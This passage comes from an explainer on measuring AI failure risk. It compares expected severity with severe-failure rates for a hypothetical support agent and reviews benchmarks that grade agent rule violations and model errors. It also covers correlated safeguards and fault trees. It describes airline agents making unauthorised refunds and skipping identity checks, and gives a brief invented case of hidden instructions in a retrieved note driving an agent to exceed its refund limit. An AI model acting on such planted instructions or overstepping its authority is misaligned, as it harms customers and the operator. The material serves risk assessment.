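Together they come to $0.08, the same as the sum of the four risk scores. To see why, imagine that the company pays for each failure one dollar at a time. Every failure has a first dollar, so the company pays a first dollar with probability 0.021101. Only modes B, C and D have a twentieth dollar, which it pays with probability 0.001101. It pays a 20,000th dollar with probability one in a million. Adding up these probabilities over all 20,000 dollars gives the average cost of a conversation. In general, for any severity S that is never negative,

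expected severity = ∫ P(S ≥ t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

The risk scores instead divide the same area into horizontal bands, one for each failure mode. A band's height is the mode's probability, and its length is the mode's cost. Mode A's band is 0.02 high and $1 long, while mode D's is one millionth high and $20,000 long, so each has an area of two cents.

Mode D would be invisible on an ordinary graph. Costs above $200 take up 99% of the width, and the staircase there is far too low to see. Logarithmic scales on both axes solve this, but then the area on the page no longer shows the expected severity.

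### What one figure implies about the other

Since both figures come from the same curve, knowing one might be expected to reveal something about the other. It does, but only in one direction. Every failure at or above the threshold adds at least the threshold amount to the total loss, so there can't be too many of them if the average loss is small. This is Markov's inequality:

severe-failure rate ≤ expected severity ÷ severity threshold

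On the graph, a rectangle as wide as the threshold and as high as the curve at that point always fits under the curve, so its area can't exceed the total.

Suppose the company's finance department knows only that failures cost $0.08 per conversation on average. It can still work out that failures costing $20,000 or more occur in at most four conversations per million, because 0.08 ÷ 20,000 = 0.000004. The true rate is one per million. For failures costing $200 or more, the upper limit is 400 per million and the true rate is 101 per million.

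The ceiling can also be very loose. At a threshold of $201, it is still almost 0.0004, but the true rate has dropped to one in a million because unauthorised refunds no longer count. A company that relied on the average alone to guarantee no more than one $20,000 failure per million conversations would have to reduce that average to two cents. The support agent already meets that limit, although its average cost is four times as high.

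An expected severity of $0.08 does not imply that an agent has any severe failures. An agent that left 8% of requests unresolved and never did anything worse would have that average, and so would an agent whose only failures were disclosing records in four conversations per million. At a threshold of $1,000, the first agent has a severe-failure rate of zero and the second has a rate of 0.000004.

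A severe-failure rate sets a minimum for expected severity but no maximum. If 0.000101 of conversations end in a loss of at least $200, the average loss per conversation must be at least $0.0202. But if each disclosure cost $20 million instead of $20,000, the severe-failure rate would stay the same at every threshold up to $20,000, while expected severity would rise from eight cents to $20.06.

### Two agents whose curves cross

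This matters when a company chooses between systems. Suppose a supplier offers the support company a second agent that fails in the same four ways, with the same cost for each failure but different probabilities.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Request left unresolved ($1) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| B. Wrong billing advice ($20) | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| C. Unauthorised refund ($200) | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
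| D. Disclosure of another customer's records ($20,000) | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| Rate of any failure | 0.021101 | 0.040553 |
| Rate at $20 or more | 0.001101 | 0.000553 |
| Rate at $200 or more | 0.000101 | 0.000053 |
| Rate at $20,000 or more | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| Expected severity | $0.08 | $0.12 |

The second agent leaves twice as many requests unresolved. It gives wrong advice and issues unauthorised refunds half as often, which makes it look about twice as reliable at a threshold of $20 or $200, but it discloses records three times as often. A company would therefore buy the second agent if it set its threshold at $100 but keep the first if it set it at $1,000.

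Such a reversal is possible because the two curves cross twice. If one agent's curve lay below the other's at every severity, that agent would have the lower severe-failure rate at every threshold. It would also have the lower expected severity, because the area under its curve would be smaller. The company could then choose the threshold later. When the curves cross, whoever chooses the threshold after seeing the results can choose which agent ranks better. Srivastava requires assessors to fix the maximum tolerable rate before a test, and fixing the severity threshold in advance seems just as necessary.

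The first agent's expected severity is four cents a conversation lower. Modes A, B and C cost six cents in total for either agent, so the difference comes entirely from the second agent's two extra disclosures per million conversations. Disclosures are also the failures that the company is least likely to have seen. If they occur independently, the second agent has a 74% chance of getting through a month of 100,000 conversations without one, and the first has a 90% chance. In a month when neither disclosed anything, both agents would appear from the logs to cost about six cents a conversation. The average includes failures too rare to appear in the logs only if somebody estimates them separately.

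The company might also compare both agents with the human staff they would replace. Srivastava uses the term "incremental loss" for an agent's loss minus the loss from such a baseline, which can be negative. If mistakes by staff cost ten cents per conversation, the first agent would save two cents per conversation and the second would cost two cents more.

### From one conversation to a year

Rates per conversation are convenient for testing, but a company faces the consequences over months and years. At 100,000 conversations a month, the first agent handles 1.2 million a year, so its disclosure rate of one in a million means an average of 1.2 disclosures a year.

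That is not the same as the probability of having a disclosure, which obviously can't be more than 1. If p is the probability per conversation and the conversations are independent, the probability of at least one disclosure in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a million and n at 1.2 million, the first agent has about a 70% chance of disclosing somebody's records at least once during the year, and about a one-in-three chance of doing so at least twice. The second agent has a 97% chance of at least one disclosure.

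The company can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. If it wants no more than a 5% chance of any disclosure in a year, it needs a disclosure rate of about one in 23 million conversations. If traffic doubled, it would need a rate of about one in 47 million.

At the same rate, an individual customer who contacts support four times in a year has about a four in a million chance of being shown someone else's records that year. The person whose records are shown may not have contacted support at all, so a rate per conversation doesn't directly give that person's risk.

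The formula relies heavily on failures being independent. Zhao notes that requests to a language model can share retrieved documents, caches and incidents. Suppose that disclosures happen only when the search index breaks, and that each break reveals records in ten conversations before anyone notices. The rate per conversation could still be one in a million, with 1.2 disclosures a year on average. But there would be only 0.12 incidents a year, so the chance of any disclosure in a given year would be about 11% instead of 70%. More years would pass without a disclosure, and any year with one would have at least ten, while the severe-failure rate and expected severity per conversation would stay the same.

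Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, restrict their model to tasks that each begin in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier ones. They say that agents need a different approach if they carry memory from task to task or if their tool use links one task to the next. An example would be a support agent that keeps notes on customers between conversations.

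### What each figure leaves out

With a threshold of $100, the severe-failure rate excludes modes A and B, although they account for half of the support agent's expected severity. If the share of unresolved requests rose from 2% to 20%, the company would lose an extra $18,000 a month and annoy 18,000 more customers, but the severe-failure rate would not change. Anyone who uses a threshold is assuming that small harms don't matter much even in large numbers, or that someone else is tracking them.

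The rate also does not reflect how far a failure exceeds the threshold. An unauthorised refund of $200 and a disclosure that costs $20,000 each count as one severe failure. A report can address this by also giving the average cost of a severe failure. At the $100 threshold, this is about $396 for the first agent and $1,321 for the second. The second agent has about half as many severe failures, but they are more than three times as expensive on average. Multiplying each agent's rate by its average gives the cost of severe failures per conversation, which is four cents for the first agent and seven for the second.

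Expected severity includes every failure at its full cost, but it combines them into one average, which hides how much the cost varies from year to year. The first agent's disclosures cost an average of $24,000 a year, but no actual year costs that amount. In about three years out of ten there are no disclosures and the cost is zero, and in the rest it is $20,000, $40,000 or more. The average may be enough for a company that can pay in the bad years. For a small firm that a single lawsuit could close, it leaves out the most important fact, which is how likely a severe failure is. The many conversations that went well also don't help a customer whose payment history has leaked.

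Srivastava notes that expected loss can be small while a severe outcome remains possible, and so asks for a separate figure, the stressed loss. This is the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible, and calculating it doesn't require a probability. For the support agent, the scenario might be a broken search index that reveals records in 500 conversations over a weekend. At $20,000 each, that would cost $10 million, more than 100 times the agent's expected annual loss of $96,000. Measures of the tail, such as the average loss in the worst 0.01% of cases, serve a similar purpose, but Srivastava would use them only when they can be calculated from a defensible distribution of losses. A company that has never had a disclosure doesn't have such a distribution yet, but it can still check whether it could survive a $10 million loss.

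## What do severity measurements of language models and agents show?

The probabilities and costs in the support agent example are invented. A company with a real agent would have to measure its own. Most published tests would give it limited help, because they count failures without grading their severity. A few recent studies grade severity, but their results depend heavily on the scale, the weights and the raters.

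### A safety score for AI agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web or reading a spreadsheet. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent can change bookings and pay refunds, so it resembles the support example. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and this study used only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times.

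An AI judge, GPT-4o, then read the full record of each attempt and looked for broken rules. On τ-bench, the rules forbid making unauthorised changes to bookings, issuing wrong charges or refunds, skipping identity checks and giving in to customers who push for exceptions. A broken rule counts even if it does no damage, for example when an agent skips the identity check and the caller turns out to be the account holder.

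The judge also rates severity from 0 to 10, and the researchers convert the rating into a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). If one attempt contains several violations, only the worst counts. The safety score is then

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

where the last term is the average weight among attempts with a violation. The product is an expected severity, so very different agents can have the same score. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits the mildest kind in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99.

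Under these weights, one violation of the worst kind counts as much as four of the mildest, but in the support example one disclosure of records does as much harm as 100 unauthorised refunds. The judge's instructions suggest rating the exposure of personal data 6 to 8, a range they label "high", but the conversion treats everything from 5.5 to 8 as medium. A leak of customer records would therefore usually weigh 0.5, the same as two mild violations.

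Rabanser and colleagues credit the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, although those two had objected to multiplying probability by consequence.

### Why safety is not part of the reliability score

The study also gives each agent an overall reliability score, which is the average of its scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency measures whether repeated attempts turn out the same way. Predictability measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and robustness measures how well it copes with rephrased requests and broken tools. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They want any decline in safety treated as a separate, hard constraint.

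Another reason, according to Princeton's *Methodology*, is that safety concerns broken rules rather than how well the agent performs its task. The team also says in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* that it is still working out how to measure safety.

The worry about averages is reasonable, but it also applies to the safety score. If a catastrophe has a weight of 1, the agent in the team's example would score 0.99.

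The overall reliability score excludes safety, so it has no severity threshold. For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so an agent that fails all five attempts scores 1, the same as one that succeeds in all five. A failure that only wastes the customer's time counts the same as a failure that results in the wrong refund. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the 2024 model broke a rule in 64% of attempts and had an overall reliability of 0.70. Its reliability would have been the same if it had broken no rules but otherwise performed identically.

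Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that what they measure isn't reliability in the classical engineering sense, which requires an agreed definition of failure and an operational profile. They argue that neither exists yet for general-purpose agents. Their main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only a little. It doesn't follow that newer models fail as severely as older ones.

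### What the airline agents did wrong

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for every model. The newest models broke fewer rules, and high-severity violations were rare. Safety scores also depend on the setting. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a safety score of 1.00 on GAIA and 0.96 on τ-bench, where the agent handles other people's money and bookings.

The dashboard splits safety into compliance, which is the share of attempts without a violation, and a harm score, which is 1 minus the average weight of the violations. A higher harm score is better, but the score can fall when an agent improves. If a hypothetical agent commits four mild violations and one of the worst kind over 100 tasks, and its developers then eliminate the mild ones, the average weight rises and the harm score falls, even though the agent commits fewer violations.

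| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a mild violation | 4 | 0 |
| Tasks with a violation of the worst kind | 1 | 1 |
| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Average weight of violations | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Harm score | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Safety score | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The harm score falls from 0.60 to zero, although the agent does nothing worse than before. The real results show a similar pattern. Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports violations in 33% of attempts and a harm score of 0.419, where higher is better. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports violations in only 8% of attempts but a slightly worse harm score of 0.400. Anyone comparing only the harm scores would choose Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though it broke rules about four times as often.

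The τ-bench results don't fit well with Rabanser and colleagues' description of harm scores as generally high, meaning that most violations were of low to moderate severity. In Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an earlier table of 13 agents, no harm score is above 0.50, so the average violation was of at least medium severity.

The newest results also rest on very few violations. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a compliance of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.400. These figures are consistent with 78 attempts (three per task) but not with 130 (five per task). If there were 78, five contained a violation. The figures in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* are consistent with four out of 78. GPT-5.5 completed far more tasks than GPT-5.2 (79.5% against 60.3%) but has a slightly lower safety score (0.962 against 0.968), and about one attempt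 accounts for that difference.

The weights of GPT-5.5's five violations average 0.6, so they add up to 3. That total could come from one violation of the worst level and four medium ones, or from two of the worst, one medium and two mild. The worst violations therefore occurred in either 1.3% or 2.6% of attempts, and the safety score is the same in both cases.

### Factual errors on a scale from 0 to 4

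Factual errors are much more common than broken rules, so their severity is easier to study. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions to 21 open-weight models. AI judges scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 in half-point steps. A score of 2 might be giving the wrong year for a major event, 3 citing the wrong law in answer to a legal question, and 4 inventing a statute or court case. Nobody acted on the answers, so the scores measure the errors themselves and not their consequences.

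On the full set, the models made at least one error in 50% to 66% of their answers. These rates are high partly because even a trivial imprecision counts as an error and because the harder questions include traps meant to make models confidently make things up. An AI model wrote all the questions, so the rates shouldn't be taken as those an ordinary user would see.

Wang also gives each model's number of errors per million questions at or above each of six severity levels, which are six points on the model's exceedance curve. At severity 3 or more, the counts range from about 3,000 to 63,000. The table shows five of the models.

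| Model | Error rate, all 10,000 questions | Error rate, set used for the counts | Errors of severity 3 or more, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.8% | 38.7% | 62,742 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.5% | 45.0% | 52,915 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 60.7% | 9,750 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 61.2% | 59.2% | 3,252 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.4% | 55.3% | 3,012 |

On the full set, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 4 Maverick have almost the same error rate, but Gemma's rate of severe errors is about 21 times as high. The caption to the counts gives the number of questions as 10,000, but the text gives 4,000, which fits the smallest non-zero entries of about 250 per million, or one in 4,000. In that smaller set, Gemma's error rate was much lower than Maverick's. Some of the gap in severe errors may come from the scoring. Two judges were supposed to score each answer, but the second often failed to return a score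 for small models, and the five models with the most severe errors are all small. For Phi-3.5-mini, one of the small models, only 95 of 4,000 answers have two scores.

Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-Next is more reliable because their error rates are within two percentage points of each other in both sets. Llama makes three times as many severe errors (about 39 compared with 13 in 4,000 questions).

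In these counts, the curves for two real models, Mistral Medium 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, also cross. Mistral Medium 3 has more errors at severity 2 or more (160,566 per million against 95,750) but fewer at 2.5 or more (18,177 against 25,000). As with the two support agents, which model looks better depends on the threshold.

Wang's main result uses a different measure, taken from earthquake research, which is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of the number of errors at or above each severity. Each extra point of severity cuts that number to a tenth if the slope is 1, but only to about a third if it is 0.5, so a lower slope means that severe errors make up a larger share of all errors. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had similar error rates but clearly different slopes when the severity scores came from human ratings, and 31 did when the scores came from AI judges.

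Counts of errors at or above a given severity are a better guide than the slopes. In the leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral 14B both have an error rate of 58.6%, but their slopes are 0.655 and 1.122, which suggests that DeepSeek makes relatively more severe errors. However, the two models have almost the same number of errors at severity 3 or more (4,261 and 4,260 per million), and DeepSeek has fewer at severity 2.5 or more.

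The slopes are misleading because the fitting method used a different starting severity for each model. On the full set, the fit started at 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral. When Ministral's fit also starts at 0.5, its slope drops to 0.534, below DeepSeek's. The same problem affects the finding that larger models have proportionally more severe errors. Among 14 models of the same general design, the correlation between size and slope changes from −0.56 with the method's starting points to +0.84 when every fit starts at 1.5.

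The ranking by slope also depends on using nine severity levels, while many organisations use four. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and with five levels the correlation was 0.16.

In a manual check of 340 answers that the AI judges had scored 2, a third deserved 0 or 0.5. The share ranged from 15% to 55% across models, with 20 answers checked per model. If the judges exaggerated as unevenly at severity 3, 85% of the errors they scored 3 would be truly severe for one model but only 45% for another. Two equally good models could then appear to differ almost twofold in severe errors. The threefold gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next is larger, but not by a comfortable margin. Wang, an independent researcher, left out proprietary models and models trained to reason at length, so the figures are little evidence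 about the strongest current systems.

### Can minor errors predict severe ones?

If small mistakes could predict large ones, a company could estimate an agent's rate of large mistakes by counting its small ones and fitting a curve, without waiting for a disclosure of records. Wang tried this by fitting each model's slope to its errors on the two easiest tiers of questions, then using that slope to predict the number of errors of severity 3 or more on the two hardest.

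The attempt failed because the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.44, below the minimum of 0.75 that Wang had set in advance. Only 4 of the 21 predictions came within a factor of 1.5 of the true count, and the other 17 were all too low. The slopes were about the same on easy and hard questions, but the hard ones produced more errors at every severity, and Wang could not tell from the easy answers how many more.

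A deeper obstacle may be that severe errors are often of a different kind from mild ones. Three human raters classified a sample of errors by cause. At the lowest severities, 71% were failures to recall a fact correctly and none were inventions. At severity 2 and above, 14% were failures of recall and 39% were inventions. The scale itself explains part of this difference, because it reserves scores of 3.5 and 4 for inventions. The difference still fits the example of the support agent, where a high number of unresolved requests does not indicate whether the agent can open the wrong customer's account.

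A weak ranking could still be useful for deciding which of several models to test more thoroughly, but it can't supply the probability for mode D.

### Severe harm in medical advice

Medical researchers have gone further than most in reporting severe harm separately. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 written consultations in which doctors had asked specialists at Stanford for advice. The cases cover ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants with changes to details that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

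For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A 1 means taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 means omitting it could. Ratings of 2 and 8 indicate moderate harm in the same way, 3 and 7 indicate mild harm, and 4 to 6 mean the action's value is uncertain. An AI grader then compared each model's advice with the list.

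The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. This is a severe-failure rate with a case as the exposure unit. It reflects the harm that could result if someone followed the advice exactly, rather than observed harm to patients.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an essential test. A hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing would have made a severe error in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems. On the Princeton safety score, by contrast, an airline agent that declined every request would break none of the rules and score a perfect 1.00.

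Wu and colleagues also calculate a combined score that rewards good advice and penalises errors by severity. A severe error weighs as much as 3 moderate or 24 mild ones, compared with only 2 medium or 4 mild ones under the Princeton weights. Neither set of weights comes from measured harm. Wu and colleagues searched for weights that kept the ranking of models stable, which is useful for a leaderboard but doesn't establish that 24 mild errors are as bad as one severe error. The severe-failure rate doesn't require such weights because it doesn't add different severities together.

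A randomised trial with 101 doctors used the same score. Those with access to an AI assistant did better than those without, but they left out many of its good suggestions and still scored below the strongest models working alone.

The benchmark provides much less evidence than 1,100 separate cases would, because errors tend to recur across variants of the same case. The AI grader often counted an action as omitted when the advice only implied it, which may have inflated the error rates. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe, and otherwise it dropped to a lower level, which would have reduced the rate of severe errors.

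### How far raters agree on severity

The unanimity rule was needed because physicians often disagree about severity. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement on appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they count three ratings as agreeing if they fall within a three-point range. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm.

The AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another on whether a piece of advice contained an action on the list (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The AI never had to judge how severe each action was, because the physicians had already set its severity.

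Agreement is worse when AI judges assign severity themselves. In Wang's study, reliability on a similar scale was 0.66 for a single human rater and 0.85 for the average of three. It was 0.37 for a single AI judge and 0.55 for the average of two. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes a panel of AI judges for medical answers, cites a study by Nasser in which language models had almost no agreement with each other on absolute scores (about 0.04), although each was consistent with itself. A judge's consistency is therefore poor evidence that its ratings are right.

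Small error rates in judges matter most when severe failures are rare. Wang compared AI judges with a human rater on 100 answers. The published percentages imply that the human rated two answers at a severity of 3 or more, while the judges flagged those two and seven others. The judges wrongly flagged only 7% of the answers the human rated below 3, but this made severe failures look more than four times as common as they were.

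The effect would be far greater for the support agent, which has about ten severe failures in 100,000 conversations a month at a threshold of $100. A judge that wrongly flagged 7% of the other conversations would report about 7,000 severe failures, and that figure would hardly change if the company eliminated every real one. Staff could still use the judge to narrow the search, reading only the flagged conversations instead of all 100,000. This works only if the judge misses very few severe failures, and two correctly flagged answers are not much evidence of that.

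Disagreements between raters affect a severe-failure rate and an expected severity differently. If raters disagree about whether a disclosure of records is a $20,000 loss or a $50,000 loss, the expected severity depends on which figure is used, but the rate stays the same as long as both figures exceed the threshold. The rate does depend on how raters settle cases close to the threshold. If two physicians rate an omission 9 and the third rates it 8, it is a severe error under a majority rule and a moderate one under the unanimity rule. Two studies could therefore report different rates for the same advice, so researchers who publish a rate need to state who rated the failures and how the raters resolved disagreements.

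## How are the risks of separate failures added up to a system figure?

A company usually learns about its agent's failures one type at a time. The finance department knows what bad refunds cost, and the engineers have a count of unresolved requests. To get a figure for the whole agent, somebody has to combine these, and the two measures add up differently.

### The two sums

The expected severities of separate failures add up to the expected severity for the whole system. The support agent's four risk scores of $0.02 each add up to $0.08 per conversation, and Srivastava notes that such a sum doesn't require the failures to be independent. A conversation's total cost is the sum of what its failures cost, so the average total is the sum of the averages. If unauthorised refunds happened only on days when the billing advice was also bad, some days would be much worse than others, but the average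 would still be $0.08 per conversation.

The one condition is that nobody counts a loss twice. Suppose wrong billing advice leads to a $200 refund, and the company records it under both mode B and mode C. The sum then includes $400 for a $200 loss.

For the severe-failure rate, each mode contributes its own probability times the chance that its severity reaches the threshold:

severe-failure rate = sum over modes of P(mode) × P(severity ≥ threshold | mode)

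Each mode in the example has a fixed cost, so the last factor is either 0 or 1, and at a threshold of $100 the sum is 0.000101. In practice, costs vary within a mode. If half of the unauthorised refunds were for $80 and half for $320, mode C would contribute only 0.00005 and the sum would fall to 0.000051. Mode C's risk score would stay at $0.02 because the average refund would still be $200.

A company that has kept only the risk scores can't work out this rate. With a $100 threshold, a failure mode that scores two cents could add no severe failures per million conversations (mode A), 100 (mode C) or one (mode D). The company has to store probability and severity separately and multiply them last.

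Adding scores built from ranks gives a total that depends on how the failures are divided into modes. Suppose the company splits mode C into refunds to the wrong person and refunds above the limit, each occurring once in 20,000 conversations. Neither of the two sums changes. But each half would get a risk priority number of at least 6 × 3 × 7 = 126, so the total for unauthorised refunds would rise from 168 to at least 252, even though the agent hasn't changed.

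Adding uncertain figures lowers the confidence that can be guaranteed for the total. If the company has a 95% upper limit for the rate of each of its four modes, the sum of those limits is an upper limit for the total with a guaranteed confidence of only 80%, since each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% sure of the total, it needs a 98.75% upper limit for each mode.

### Failures that overlap

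The support agent example assumes for convenience that no two failures occur in the same conversation, which is unrealistic. When failures can coincide, the sum of their probabilities is still the average number of failures per conversation, but it overstates the share of conversations with at least one failure. That share is between the largest single probability and the sum. For the support agent, the range would be narrow, from 0.02 to 0.021101, because unresolved requests are more common than all other failures combined. With ten equally common failure modes, the sum could be as much as ten times the actual share.

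Losses can also overlap: a conversation with several failures may cost only as much as the worst of them. In that case, Srivastava's bounds put the expected loss between the largest single score and the sum of the scores, here between two and eight cents. A company that knows the probabilities and costs behind the scores can narrow this range a great deal. Even with as much overlap as possible, the expected loss would fall only to about 7.7 cents, because at least 19 out of 20 unresolved requests don't coincide with a more expensive failure. If the overlap is unknown, the sum is the cautious choice.

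The sum can understate the total risk when failures make each other worse. An agent that reveals a customer's records and then gives that customer wrong advice about freezing the account may do more damage than the two failures would do separately. Neither addition rule counts this extra damage unless assessors list the combination as its own failure mode. To find such combinations, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to go through pairs of a system's characteristics and write a new scenario wherever a pair creates a risk that neither creates alone. For example, the abilities to read customer accounts and to send email are each fairly harmless in a support agent, but an agent with both can email records to a stranger.

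### Safeguards that fail together

Dependence between failures causes the largest errors when a company multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards. Suppose it backs up the payment hold, which misses one unauthorised refund in ten, with a fraud filter that misses one in five. If the two fail independently, both miss the same refund with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. At ten unauthorised refunds a month, one would get through every five months on average.

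Without independence, the two miss rates show only that the probability that the filter and the hold both miss is between 0 and 0.1. It is 0 if the filter catches everything the hold misses, and 0.1 if it catches none of it, in which case one refund a month gets through and the filter makes no difference. Srivastava takes these bounds from the mathematician Maurice Fréchet and would use them unless somebody has demonstrated independence.

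Real safeguards often have something in common. A common-cause failure is one in which several parts or safeguards fail together for one shared reason, and Srivastava's list of reasons includes shared code, data, vendors and credentials. Suppose the hold and the filter both look customers up in the same database, which is unavailable for 5% of unauthorised refunds. During an outage both of them fail. If they fail independently the rest of the time, and their overall miss rates are still 0.1 and 0.2, the probability that both fail is

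0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.158 ≈ 0.058

This is almost three times the figure for independent safeguards. The possible error from assuming independence grows as safeguards are added. Three safeguards that each miss one case in ten together let through one in a thousand if they are independent, but one in ten if they share all their weaknesses.

To measure how often both safeguards fail together, the company would have to force unauthorised refunds with both running, then do the same with their shared database degraded, and count how many get past both. Testing each safeguard separately produces only the 0.1 and the 0.2.

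Touzet and colleagues observe that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. The tools they recommend include the Bayesian network, a diagram of events that gives each event a separate probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that influence it. In such a network, the filter's chance of failing would be 1 during a database outage and about 0.16 otherwise, instead of 0.2 in both cases.

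### Tasks with many steps

Agents increasingly carry out long tasks, so the risk per step has to be added up to a risk per task. The support company might let its agent resolve a billing dispute in 50 steps, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a severe failure. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one severe failure in a task is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Multiplying 50 by 0.0001 gives nearly the same answer, and this shortcut works as long as the result is small. With a 1% chance of failure at each of 100 steps, the shortcut gives 100%, while the correct answer is about 63%. The shortcut calculates the average number of failures per task, which is one here, but some tasks have several failures and others have none.

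If the steps aren't independent, the share of tasks with a severe failure could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.5%. It is near the low end when the failures are concentrated in the same few tasks. This range assumes that each step fails once in 10,000 times in the middle of a task, but developers may have measured that rate by testing each step separately from a clean start. An agent that opens the wrong customer's account at step 3 is likely to do worse at steps 4 to 50 than it did in those tests, so the true figure could be well above 0.5%. Developers can avoid this problem by counting failures over complete tasks.

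The count has to include failures that happen before the agent's final reply. Srivastava points out that this reply can be correct even though the agent exceeded its authority earlier. In an invented example, an agent retrieves a note containing hidden instructions and attempts a refund above its limit, while sending the customer a sensible answer.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers in other industries draw diagrams to keep track of which probabilities to add and which to multiply. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main types. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and an event tree works forwards from an initiating event to its possible consequences. Nuclear engineers use both, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi,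 Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

Take the disclosure of another customer's records. For this to happen, the agent must retrieve the wrong record *and* an output filter must fail to block it. The agent retrieves the wrong record if the search index returns the wrong file (say, in 6 conversations out of 100,000) *or* if the agent mixes up two customers (in 4 out of 100,000). An "or" calls for addition and an "and" for multiplication. If the filter misses one wrong record in a hundred, the tree gives

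(0.00006 + 0.00004) × 0.01 = 0.000001

which is the probability of mode D. The tree also helps to compare repairs. Halving the filter's miss rate would halve the number of disclosures, while halving the mix-ups would prevent only a fifth of them.

The multiplication assumes that the filter works equally well whatever the cause. Suppose that in one index error out of ten, the wrong file also carries the current customer's name. The filter compares names, so it would let every such file through, and disclosures would occur in about seven conversations per million instead of one.

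An event tree continues from the disclosure to its possible costs. The $20,000 used so far could be the average cost of several outcomes, such as these.

| Does the recipient report the leak? | If not, does an audit find it? | Probability, given a disclosure | Cost | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | | 0.6 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| No | No | 0.2 | $70,000 | $14,000 |

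The contributions add up to $20,000, so mode D's risk score is still two cents. A severe-failure rate with a threshold of $50,000 would count only the last row, giving 0.2 per million conversations. That row also accounts for 70% of the average cost, so finding leaks faster would be a good way to reduce the average.

Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that such trees are enough for AI. An engineer can break a power grid down into generators, lines and transformers and combine their known failure rates, but nobody can yet do this for a neural network, and an AI system may fail in ways that no diagram shows. The disclosure tree avoids the first problem by treating the language model as a single component that mixes up customers 4 times in 100,000. This rate is a count that doesn't explain why the mix-ups happen, so it may no longer hold after the next update to the model.

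### The chain from failure to harm

Together, the two trees supply the three factors that Srivastava multiplies to estimate the harm from failures: the probability of a failure, the probability that it leads to harm, and the average severity of that harm. Srivastava first published this chain with Tanmay Sah, in a paper on automation risk. In that version, the degree of automation affects the probability that a failure leads to harm but not the probability of the failure itself, and harm can't occur without a failure. R-BED, Srivastava's framework of November 2026, drops these assumptions. All three factors depend on the complete system, including its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. The company uses separate chains for harm from intended behaviour and harm from misuse, and adds them to the total. The misuse chain begins with the probability that somebody attempts it, which can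 change as soon as the defences change.

The last factor is the average severity of the failures that cause harm, which can differ from the average for all failures. Suppose half of the support agent's unauthorised refunds are for $100 and half for $300, and the payment hold misses 5% of the small ones and 15% of the large ones. Three-quarters of the refunds that get past the hold are then large, so their average is $250. Since the hold misses 10% of unauthorised refunds overall, the expected loss is $25 per unauthorised refund. Using the $200 average for all unauthorised refunds instead would give $20, which is too low. Unlike adding averages, multiplying them is safe only if each one applies to the cases left over from the previous step.

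A chain of decent safeguards can still let many failures through. Srivastava considers a monitoring team that must detect a failure, respond in time and then contain the damage. If it detects 90% of failures, responds in time to 80% of those and contains 80% of those, it stops only about 58% of all failures. The harm falls by the same 58% only if the team is no better at catching harmless failures than harmful ones.

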